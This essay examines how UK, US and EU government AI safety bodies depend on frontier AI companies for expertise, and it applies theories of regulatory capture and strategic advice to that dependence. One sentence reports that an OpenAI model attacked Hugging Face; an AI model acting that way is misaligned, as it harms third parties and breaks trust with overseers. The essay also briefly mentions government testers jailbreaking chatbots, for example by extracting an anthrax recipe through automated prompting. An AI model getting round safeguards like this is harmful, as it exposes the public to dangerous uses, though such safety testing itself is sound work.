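# Industry as the main source of technical expertise for government AI safety bodies

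## The government bodies and what companies know that they do not

Government AI safety bodies are public offices that test, study or supervise the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. The offices are young and mostly small. They depend on the few private companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for access to the models, engineering help, technical advice and many of their own staff. Officials can learn a great deal this way, but they can also end up knowing only what a company chose to show them, or seeing the technology as the company sees it.

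The three most important bodies here are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US government's testing centre (CAISI) and the European Commission's AI Office. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed institutes similar to UK AISI.

### Who can compel a company

UK AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at Downing Street. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and that Sunak recalled the pace of development had surprised even them. Sunak announced the institute in November 2023, at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, as the successor to a smaller Frontier AI Taskforce.

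The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information voluntarily between companies, governments and researchers. The institute would not act as a regulator, declare any system "safe", or take responsibility for a company's decision to release a model.

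On 14 February 2025 the government changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security". Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, told a conference in Munich that the institute's work would stay the same, according to Professional Security's *AI safety report*. In July 2026 a reorganisation moved the institute from the science department to the Cabinet Office, nearer the prime minister, as set out in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. Neither change gave the institute legal powers. In November 2026 a House of Commons select committee listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of any statutory power to access models. The committee found that UK AISI's work depends on voluntary cooperation and on its ability to attract talent, and it wanted a separate regulator to hold the legal powers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons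 Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. At the end of that month the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking the companies to be transparent, and he offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

The American body began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, a change that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from "safety". ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department's stated reason, that national security had too long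 been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* explains that President Trump signed an order in late September 2026 telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". By mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though the older abbreviation, CAISI, is still more familiar.

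NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes the centre as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government". Its job is to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign models. It is also meant to help companies write voluntary standards and to defend American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. That last task gives the centre a reason to stay on good terms with the firms it tests, whatever its testers think of a given model.

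CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements with their developers. No statute defines its role, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to it. Other federal offices can compel companies to act. In 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the technology only days before Anthropic took it offline, and Transformer judged that those evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

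Its leadership has been unsettled too. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs the Commerce Department office that oversees CAISI, took over as acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. A plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House emerged in October, according to a report from the news site The Information relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

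The EU AI Office is the only one of the three bodies backed by legal powers. The European Commission set it up in 2024, and it supervises general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks and be built into other firms' products) under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from a company. If those are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access that may extend to the source code. It can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, so there is little record of their use, and the usefulness of the inspection power depends on having staff who can exercise it.

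In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that UK AISI's approach was failing to assure anyone that AI systems were safe, and called for statutory powers to replace the voluntary arrangement. The Commons committee reached much the same view two and a half years later.

### Money and headcount

UK AISI is much better funded than its American counterpart. It has £66 million for each financial year and more than 100 technical staff, according to the AI Security Institute's *About* page. The institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) counted just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, so the team has roughly tripled. The New York Times counted about 100 employees in all in May 2026, which seems too low if the institute has 100 technical staff plus policy, operations and strategy teams. The newspaper may have been rounding, or the institute may have grown since. The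 newspaper also put the government's total backing at £360 million, which is more than five years of funding at £66 million a year. The UK government claims in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the institute has the biggest testing team of any government-backed AI body in the world, and the American figures do not contradict this.

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its workload grew over the same period. Transformer reported that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If both counts cover the same kinds of staff and the UK total is a little over 100, CAISI has around thirty.

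Reports disagree on how far apart the two budgets are because they count CAISI's funding differently. In July 2026 Transformer reported that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put CAISI's allocation at about one-eighth of the British budget. Neither budget had changed nearly that much in four months. The Associated Press counted only CAISI's yearly $10 million. Transformer counted about $15 million, because it added half of a $10 million loan that CAISI can spend over two years. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. At the exchange rate The New York Times used, UK AISI's £66 million is about $88 million. That is just under six times $15 million and nearly nine times $10 million, which is close to the Associated Press' rough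 figure. The eightfold ratio is the better guide to what Congress provides each year, and the sixfold ratio to what CAISI could spend in 2026.

The gap may widen. In October 2026 the British government promised UK AISI a further £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. No period was given for the sum, so it cannot be compared with yearly figures.

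### Four things companies have more of

Companies know more about their models than governments can find out for themselves. This gap is called expertise asymmetry, and money explains only part of it. UK AISI's founding paper described "large insight gaps between industry, governments, academia, and the public". The gap has at least four parts, which need different remedies: skilled people, computing power, private information and practical experience. A bigger budget can buy researchers and computers, but it cannot buy a company's training records or give officials practice in running a system that millions of people use.

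Few people know how to build or probe a frontier model, and most of them work for companies. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, found that 21% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2004 and nearly 70% in 2020. Stanford University's yearly AI Index report put the share at 70.7% for 2022, with 20% going to universities. These figures cover graduates who entered the job market some years ago. They don't measure industry's share of the much smaller group who have trained a frontier model, though that share is surely higher.

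At a House hearing in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top science official, told lawmakers that the people CAISI needs for testing could easily earn more in the private sector. He hoped to bring them in for "tours of duty", meaning a few years of public service in a career spent mostly elsewhere. When government bodies do hire such experts, they often hire them from the companies. UK AISI has recruited former Google DeepMind and OpenAI staff to senior posts, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led work on model alignment at OpenAI.

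Training a frontier model takes very large clusters of specialised chips. Serious testing takes fewer chips, but still a lot. One method UK AISI's testers use is to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gives an answer it should refuse. They got a recipe for anthrax from one system this way. Research on new safeguards takes more computing power than testing, because researchers have to train or alter their own models.

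UK AISI has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities, which is unusual for a government office but modest compared with industry as a whole. Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that companies owned about 40% of the computing power in their dataset of AI supercomputers in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The dataset covers perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the increase is hard to doubt. No government testing body could train its own frontier model to see how one turns out.

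**Private information about training and safeguards.** A developer knows what data it trained a model on, which behaviours it rewarded, what went wrong during training, and which filters and monitors it applies when people use the model. Outsiders can see almost none of this. According to the founding paper of 2023, most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, and no government or other outsider could verify the results. Three years later, the Commons committee still listed the lack of independent verification as one of ten weaknesses.

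UK AISI says that close collaboration with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches", but The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train and create their top models. Both could be true if companies explain their general methods but withhold the details, which seems the most likely explanation. The institute has no power to demand more, so each company decides how much to share.

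Some knowledge comes only from building and running frontier models, and industry does nearly all of that work. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The AI Index for 2025 attributed nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to industry, up from 60% for 2023. The two series are not comparable, because one ranks models by size and the other selects them for importance. On either measure, hardly any frontier model has come from a public laboratory.

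A company that runs a model sees what users ask of it, how they get around its safeguards, and how it behaves over long tasks in real settings. These records matter more now that companies sell agents, which are models that carry out many steps without a person prompting each one. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that testers have to look at every step, because checking only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss serious mistakes along the way. When an agent is in commercial use, the company that runs it or its customer holds the logs of those steps. AI companies also hold the records of accidents during development. In July 2026, Jay Obernolte, the congressman behind a bill to write CAISI into law, argued that the body's mission was urgent and cited OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a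 company that hosts AI models and tools.

### Why some reliance is unavoidable

Governments know things about the design of biological weapons and the methods of hostile intelligence services that no company may lawfully see. The founding paper argued that this is why only governments can run evaluations touching on national security. Government testers also have technical skill of their own. UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and its team took about six hours to break the safeguards on what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot and get hacking tips from it.

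But all of that work requires access to a model, and before release only the developer has copies. A regulator can read every published paper, hire well, and buy its own chips, and still have no way to learn from public sources how an unreleased model behaves. Tests of last year's version reveal little about the next one, because two models from the same company can differ sharply in what they will do.

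By the spring of 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need these versions because a model that refuses a question about nerve agents may still be able to answer it, and a user could later bypass the refusal. Only the developer of a closed model can prepare and supply such a version.

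Legal powers can stop a company from refusing access to a model, but the model stays on the company's systems. The EU AI Office can order a developer to open up a model, but it will still need the developer's engineers to provide working access and explain what the inspectors are looking at. UK AISI has to be invited, and no British law would have obliged Anthropic to let it test Mythos. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

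## How reliance on expert companies can turn into capture

A government tester who needs a developer's engineers to explain a model will probably pick up some of their opinions along with the facts. This can be harmless or even useful, but it may also lead to regulatory capture, which Carpenter and Moss define in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Theories of capture differ on whether an industry does this by offering officials or politicians something they want, by controlling what officials know, or by persuading them to share its views.

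### Money, information and outlook

George Stigler, an economist who later won the Nobel Prize, set out the material version of capture in 1971. Most economists then saw regulation as a public-spirited attempt to fix market failures. Stigler analysed it in terms of supply and demand. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), some of the demand comes from established firms, which like rules that cripple their competitors. Stigler concluded that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese quote that line in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* and note that his article never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

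George Stigler's classic examples of regulatory capture were state limits on truck weights and state occupational licences. A licence keeps newcomers out of a trade, so the people already in it can charge more. These incumbents have a lot at stake and are few enough to organise, while each customer loses too little to bother fighting. The AI equivalent would be a large developer lobbying for a licensing scheme that small developers could not afford to comply with.

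In Stigler's theory, firms would want favourable rules even if officials knew everything the firms knew. The expertise gap matters more in the theory of information capture, which Wagner set out in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). American agencies must consider every comment they receive on a proposed rule, and the law does not limit how much anyone may send. A well-funded firm can send letters, technical memos and petitions and hold meetings throughout the rulemaking. Overstretched staff struggle to keep up. Public interest groups, which have fewer scientists and lawyers, start to drop out, and the rule shifts towards what the remaining participants want. Wagner developed the theory from the US Environmental Protection Agency's rules on pollution and toxic substances, and she argued that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist and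 nobody is trying to manipulate them.

The difficulty for government AI testers is that companies choose what information to send them, not that companies flood them with it. UK AISI's researchers, for example, reportedly get no information about how companies train their top models. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) quotes the law professor Nicholas Bagley on this variant of capture, in which an agency depends on information from the firms it oversees and cannot review it sceptically. Selective disclosure can skew a decision as badly as too much information can, so it makes sense to count both as information capture.

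Kwak's own subject was American bank regulation before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. In 2003 the main regulator of national banks proposed two rules that would override more state laws on the banks' behalf. It received more than 2,700 comment letters, and apart from the form letters, the vast majority opposed the rules. The regulator made some changes but kept the core of the rules. The number of letters cannot explain that outcome, because most came from opponents.

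Kwak's explanation is cultural capture, which Engstrom (2013) describes as the "creeping colonization of ideas". Regulators, Kwak argues, are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from someone they regard as one of their own group, someone of higher status, or someone in their social circle. He supports each mechanism with studies from psychology and economics, including these:

- **Identity.** Trainee officers in the Swiss military trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although chance had decided who went where.
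- **Status.** Experimenters labelled some players "stars" after a trivia quiz, in effect at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game.
- **Relationships.** Supermarket cashiers' speed depended on the speed of the colleagues behind them, who could watch them work, but only if they often shared shifts.

None of the people in these studies were regulators. The studies suggest that the mechanisms exist, but their importance inside government offices is Kwak's inference. He supports it with an anecdote from a visit to a large financial institution in 2010, when an executive introduced himself to someone he took for an official of the new consumer protection bureau. The person, who came from a bank regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

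Cultural capture may also be harder to undo than material capture. An official who sides with an industry for personal gain would switch sides for a better offer, but one who has absorbed the industry's beliefs would not, and may not know where those beliefs came from.

### What counts as proof

A rule that suits a company is weak evidence of capture. Stigler thought researchers should work out a policy's real purpose from its effects, by looking at who gained and who lost. The economist Roger Noll saw the flaw in this: all regulation shifts money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss therefore ask for three things before anyone claims capture:

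1. An account of the public interest that is specific enough for critics to prove it wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Action by the industry, with intent, that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Suppose the EU AI Office dropped a testing requirement after developers complained that it was unworkable. If they were right, the Office took good advice. To call the change capture, a critic would have to argue that the requirement served the public, and then show that the developers caused the change by lobbying and meant to weaken the rule at the public's expense.

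People often skip the third step. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national regulator of American railroads. Olney wrote that such a commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it shows only that one interested party predicted capture.

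The public interest is also hard to define. Carpenter, writing for ProMarket, suggests looking for it in statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That approach would work reasonably well for the EU AI Office, which has the AI Act as a benchmark, but it works badly for CAISI and UK AISI. No statute sets out what either body owes the public, so anyone who accuses them of capture has to supply and defend their own standard.

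Few cases pass the whole test. Carpenter and Moss think the nearest American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the airline business until its abolition, but even there they find it hard to prove that airlines caused the policy. Kwak concedes that bank deregulation does not clearly qualify either. A bad outcome does not prove that a policy was bad when regulators chose it, and there were plausible arguments for deregulation at the time. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he went further and fully accepted that regulatory decisions have too many causes for anyone to isolate the effect of industry influence.

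Carpenter and Moss admit that their test may miss real cases, but they accept this because they think false accusations are far more common. Their insistence on intent conflicts with Wagner's theory, in which firms gain control without trying to. Proof of intent matters for deciding whether a company did something wrong, but an official designing a testing office should care more about whether the company's information distorts decisions, which can happen even if nobody intends it.

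Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than no regulation would. Capture is strong when it does so much harm that the public would be better off if the policy were scrapped or completely replaced. They also distinguish Stigler's kind of capture, in which firms obtain rules that keep competitors out, from corrosive capture, in which firms get rules or enforcement weakened. Corrosive capture is probably the more relevant worry for government AI safety bodies. UK AISI and CAISI don't issue binding rules, so a company has little to gain by seeking rules against competitors from them, but it could benefit from a narrower test or an unpublished finding.

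### Advice from a company that wants something

Biased advice can cause trouble even when companies don't bribe officials, flood them with information or win their admiration. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender who advises a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. Economists call the sender's messages cheap talk, meaning that sending them carries no direct penalty and the receiver cannot check them.

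In the simplest version, the truth is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how freely a company can safely release a new model, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (with no restrictions). The company knows the number, while the regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. The regulator wants to set the rule at the true number, and the company wants it higher by a fixed amount, b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the rule and the value that side wanted.

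Precise reports can't stay credible. If the regulator believed them, the company would add b to the truth. The regulator would learn to subtract b, the company would add more, and the reports would soon become uninformative. Vaguer reports can remain credible. If the company can only say "dangerous", "middling" or "safe", moving up a category may push the rule further than even the company wants, which gives it a reason to be honest. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium, meaning a pattern that neither side would gain by departing from alone, the company in effect reveals only which interval the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one, so the theorem stands.

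The size of b limits the number of intervals. The regulator answers each message with the midpoint of its interval. At the border between two intervals, the company must be indifferent between the two midpoints, so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. N intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if 2N(N−1)b is below 1. The regulator's expected squared error is then 1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3. The first term is the error that N equal intervals would leave, and the second is the error added by their unequal lengths.

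If b = 0.05, a small disagreement, at most three messages are credible, because three give 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, which is below 1, and four give 1.2. "Dangerous" covers the range from 0 to about 0.13, "middling" runs from there to about 0.47, and "safe" covers everything above. The regulator's expected squared error is 0.016. With no advice, the regulator would set the rule at 0.5 and the error would be 0.083, so the company's advice removes about four-fifths of the error despite its bias.

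Because "safe" covers more than half the scale and "dangerous" about an eighth, a regulator learns much more from a company's warning about its own model than from its reassurance.

With b = 0.3, even two messages give 1.2, so no advice is credible. The regulator's error stays at 0.083 however much the company says.

### When handing over the decision works better

A regulator could also let the company decide, as the American aviation regulator does when it allows Boeing's employees to certify parts of Boeing's aircraft. The company would set the rule too high by b every time, so the squared error would be b². *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares delegating with asking for advice, and finds that the less informed party does better to delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to that party's uncertainty.

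| Disagreement (b) | Credible messages | Error with advice | Error if the company decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.27 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.30 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.090 |

In this example, delegation is better for the regulator than seeking advice until b reaches about 0.29, a little beyond the point at which advice stops being credible. The company has to be vague to be believed, and that vagueness harms the regulator more than a small, constant bias in the company's decisions would. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the regulator worse off unless the conflict is extreme, which is a problem for governments that hope to delegate the checks and keep the final say.

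There are good reasons to be cautious about concluding from this that AI companies should regulate themselves. A government that can block a release often faces a yes-or-no choice, while the regulator in Dessein's model picks a point on a scale. *Accept or Reject* finds that in the yes-or-no case, when the decision-maker has no information of its own, informative advice leads to the same outcome as delegation. The company recommends approval for some bad projects along with the good ones, and the stronger its bias, the more bad projects get through.

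The company in Dessein's model also knows the truth from the start, whereas a real developer decides what to investigate. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* considers an expert who chooses what to learn. An expert that makes the decision learns which choice is best for itself, but one that has to persuade someone else knows that self-serving research will be less convincing, which can lead it to study questions that matter to both sides. A developer that must convince a government tester therefore has more reason to study misuse of its model than one that certifies its own model.

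### What the model leaves out

The regulator in Crawford and Sobel's model cannot check anything, but UK AISI and CAISI run their own tests. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a separate line of theory, begun by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, in which senders can withhold information but cannot lie. In the simplest of these models, companies end up disclosing everything, because officials assume the worst about a company that stays silent, and any company with better news than that will share it. This works only if officials know what the company could have shown them. An outside tester who has never heard of an internal experiment cannot infer anything from the company's silence about it.

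Repeated dealings encourage honesty, because a company that misleads a tester about one model is less likely to be believed about the next. Kwak accepts that close, repeated contact can help information flow, but the same contact builds the relationships through which cultural capture works. Rival experts, such as academics or competitors, can also help if they are able to contradict the company. They help less when all the experts lean the same way, as the leading developers may well do on whether governments should restrict frontier models.

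The assumption most likely to cause harm is that the regulator knows b, the gap between what it wants and what the company wants. Suppose a regulator delegates because it believes b is 0.05, but b is actually 0.6. The squared error is then 0.36, more than four times the error from setting the rule at 0.5 without consulting anyone. An AI company and a government may want nearly the same thing on how to stop a model from helping with a nerve agent. They may be much further apart on whether to delay a profitable release, and nobody has measured either gap.

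In the model, cultural capture is a change in what the official wants. If the official comes to share the company's goals completely, the company has no reason to blur its reports and the official has no reason to doubt them. The official then learns the exact truth but sets the rule too high by b, which gives the public the same result as delegation. When b is small, the public does better with this official than with an independent one who gets only vague advice. Kwak cites related work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who found that an agency's ability to learn from firms can depend on how close its preferences are to theirs. The public's benefit disappears if b grows, and an official who shares the company's outlook would have trouble noticing.

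### How exposed AI is

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that lawmaking on AI is especially prone to capture. Large technology firms are well organised and gain a great deal from favourable rules, while the costs are spread thinly across everyone else. Agencies also lack the expertise to regulate new technologies comprehensively, which is one reason they turn to the industry's experts. Dickinson, a law professor, concludes that governments should mostly leave AI to general law, such as the rules on fraud, contracts and liability for harm.

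His diagnosis is more convincing than his remedy of leaving AI to general law. That remedy would stop large developers from using AI-specific rules against small ones, but it would do nothing about corrosive capture, because a company that wants weaker oversight would get it. Courts would also face the expertise gap, since a judge hearing a negligence claim against a developer would need many of the same technical facts as a regulator.

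AI meets most of the conditions that Kwak thinks favour cultural capture. The questions are technically complex, the industry has high status and claims a social purpose, and officials and company researchers often share a background. However, one of his counterexamples may apply. People who join the Environmental Protection Agency already tend to have strong views about protecting the environment, which helps them resist polluters' influence. Many people who join government AI safety bodies probably worry about AI in a similar way. But some company researchers share that worry, and officials may come to see a developer's safety team as allies.

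Shutting companies out would also have drawbacks. The case studies in Carpenter and Moss's book, on agencies from the Food and Drug Administration to the Department of Transportation, found that capture was far from complete because checks limited the industries' influence. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a regulator that understands the company's bias never does worse on average by listening, because it can ignore uninformative messages. An office that has no other way to study an unreleased model can gain much from the developer's advice, as long as the office has a fair idea of what the developer wants.

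## Hiring and secondment from AI companies

Hiring former employees of an AI developer can help a government office learn what the developer wants and how it works. In June 2023 Britain's science department had just one AI researcher, according to the AI Security Institute, so the taskforce that became UK AISI had to find its experts elsewhere. Michelle Donelan, then the minister responsible, told MPs that December that people alleged you could fit everyone who truly understood the field "into one train carriage". She also argued that such people would naturally have some conflicts of interest, because an expert without any would have nothing to do with AI, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023).

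### Where senior staff came from

None of the three bodies appears to publish a count of its staff by previous employer. The AI Security Institute says only that its technical staff have experience in industry, academic and non-profit labs. The careers of some individuals at the three bodies are public, though:

| Person | Role | Came from |
|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | UK AISI, chief technology officer | OpenAI |
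| Geoffrey Irving | UK AISI, chief scientist | Google DeepMind, and OpenAI before that |
| Chris Summerfield | UK AISI, research director | University of Oxford |
| Adam Beaumont | UK AISI, interim director | GCHQ, a British intelligence agency |
| Paul Christiano | CAISI, head of AI safety | A non-profit, and OpenAI before that |
| Collin Burns | CAISI, director for four days | Anthropic, and OpenAI before that |
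| Chris Fall | CAISI, director from April to July 2026 | US government and academia |
| Jan Brauner | EU AI Office, safety unit | University of Oxford and RAND, a research organisation |
| Simon Möller | EU AI Office, safety unit | Google |
| Friederike Grosse-Holz | EU AI Office, safety unit | UK AISI |

At least five of these ten people have worked for a company that builds frontier models, and four of those five have worked for OpenAI. Press offices and journalists tend to name people with famous former employers, so the ten are not a fair sample. The New York Times describes UK AISI's workforce as a mix of people from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

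The EU AI Office has fewer known recruits from developers. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in autumn 2025 that the Office had more than 125 staff and had recruited 27 "technology specialists" the year before. The Office had not yet found a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser.

UK AISI also gets outside advice from its advisory board. In 2024 the board included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser, none of whom worked for an AI developer. Another member, the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford, later took a job at Anthropic.

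### Hired or lent

Unlike most people who take a government job, people on secondment remain employed by their company and expect to return to it. In a typical secondment, the employer invoices the host for the person's salary, as Tech Monitor explains, so the person stays on the company's payroll.

There is no publicly documented case of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind lending an employee to UK AISI, CAISI or the EU AI Office. Leung, Irving, Christiano and Burns were ordinary hires who had left their companies. Some UK AISI staff call their time there a "tour of duty", a phrase The New York Times uses for people who gave up company pay packages rather than for people on secondment.

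Other organisations have lent staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed UK AISI until July 2026. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* found that Faculty, a British AI consultancy, had placed an employee at DSIT. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank and consultancy, hired the civil servant in charge of the government's AI programme and seconded them straight back to their old job. openDemocracy called this a potential loophole in the rules that stop former officials from lobbying old colleagues.

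DSIT also recruits secondees in groups. It first worked with two learned societies to find academics and engineers. *DSIT opportunities*, from the trade body techUK, later advertised 25 places for industry experts to work part-time in government for 12 months. The department's own fellowship for 2026–27 offers similar terms and places fellows in its policy teams, according to a DSIT brochure. Part-time secondees may advise officials while still working for a company their advice affects.

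These records are incomplete. DSIT's *Response* to a request for information lists people it appointed in July and August 2024 under exceptions to the usual hiring rules. They include a technical specialist at UK AISI and an AI policy manager on secondment, but the department withheld both names, and the list omits the organisation that lent the policy manager. A frontier developer could have lent someone without the public knowing. The only secondment scheme UK AISI itself has announced is with Canada's institute, another government body.

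Contractors can also bring company expertise into government without joining it. Faculty, for example, lends staff to departments and also sells them AI services. Such a firm could help shape a policy and later bid for the resulting work.

### What the jobs pay

UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. Recent job advertisements for the EU AI Office offered between $55,000 and $120,000, with very little tax. Transformer reported that technical workers at top AI companies can easily earn seven figures, and in some cases hundreds of millions of dollars. These UK and EU maximums are about a fifth and an eighth, respectively, of a $1 million company package.

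For staff at AI companies, shares can matter more than salaries. The New York Times put Anthropic's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and reported in May 2026 that it could soon reach $900 billion. A stake worth $100,000 at the first valuation would be worth $22.5 million at the second, ignoring dilution from shares issued to later investors. No public salary could make up for that, so government AI safety bodies have to attract people who care more about the work than the money.

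The British government changed its usual hiring rules to make it easier to recruit from AI companies. UK AISI can pay more than typical civil service posts do and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Its advertisement for a deputy director to run recruitment and operations, *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, offered £81,000 to £117,800, so some of its researchers can earn more than a senior manager. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that UK AISI also tried out "Class Approvals", which speed up specialist hiring but keep the interviews and oversight.

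By August 2025 it had around 250 employees, about 90 of them technical, so The New York Times' count of about 100 probably covers only the technical staff.

The EU AI Office can hire only EU citizens and faces pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Its hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. At least two of its staff moved to UK AISI in 2025.

Britain's exceptions have not removed every obstacle. Peter Wallich, a former UK AISI adviser, told GovInsider that rigid promotion rules frustrate staff and that long security checks can keep experts who are new to the country out of classified discussions. He also thinks that anonymous applications and standard interview panels can make rare technical talent harder to spot. Those practices exist to make hiring fair, which is a good reason to limit any exemption to specialist posts.

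### How the conflict rules work

The best-documented example is Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who has chaired UK AISI since it was a taskforce. He invested early in Anthropic and is unpaid as chair. He first had to disclose his investments. DSIT defined what the taskforce would work on, and Sarah Munby, the department's most senior official, went through every line of his portfolio with him.

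MPs had to take the result largely on trust. The MP Rebecca Long Bailey asked whether the committee just had to take Munby's word that no conflict existed. Munby answered that this was how the process usually worked in government, and that running updates on large private holdings could move markets. DSIT later published the terms of Hogarth's agreement. Such disclosure covers financial interests much better than friendships or loyalty to former colleagues.

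Hogarth then had to sell his shares in Anthropic and two other AI companies, Conjecture and Lakera. According to DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he sold them at their value in June 2023, the month he became chair, so he could not profit from any later rise. He arranged to make no personal gain from his stake in Stability AI. He also sold his holding in Faculty, although DSIT considered the company outside the taskforce's scope.

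Selling shares works well for resolving an investor's conflict of interest but less well for a company researcher's, because researchers' pay often includes unvested equity, which is shares they receive only if they stay at the company. Someone who resigns usually loses these shares, which removes the conflict at great financial cost to them. A secondee could keep earning them while working for the government. Even people who sell their existing shares may hope for new ones if they return to the company.

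Hogarth also agreed to recuse himself from purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest. He still works at Plural, an investment firm, so he stays out of the firm's decisions on companies directly within UK AISI's scope. He may not share non-public information from the institute with outside interests.

Recusal suits a decision about one company, such as a contract. It works less well for a chair's influence over priorities, because choosing to test for cyberattacks before political persuasion affects every developer at once. Recusal can also waste expertise. If UK AISI kept former OpenAI staff away from OpenAI's models, it would lose the testers who know most about how OpenAI works.

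In the United States, a criminal law bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. Ethics rules also generally keep new officials away from matters involving a former employer for a year, unless the agency authorises an exception.

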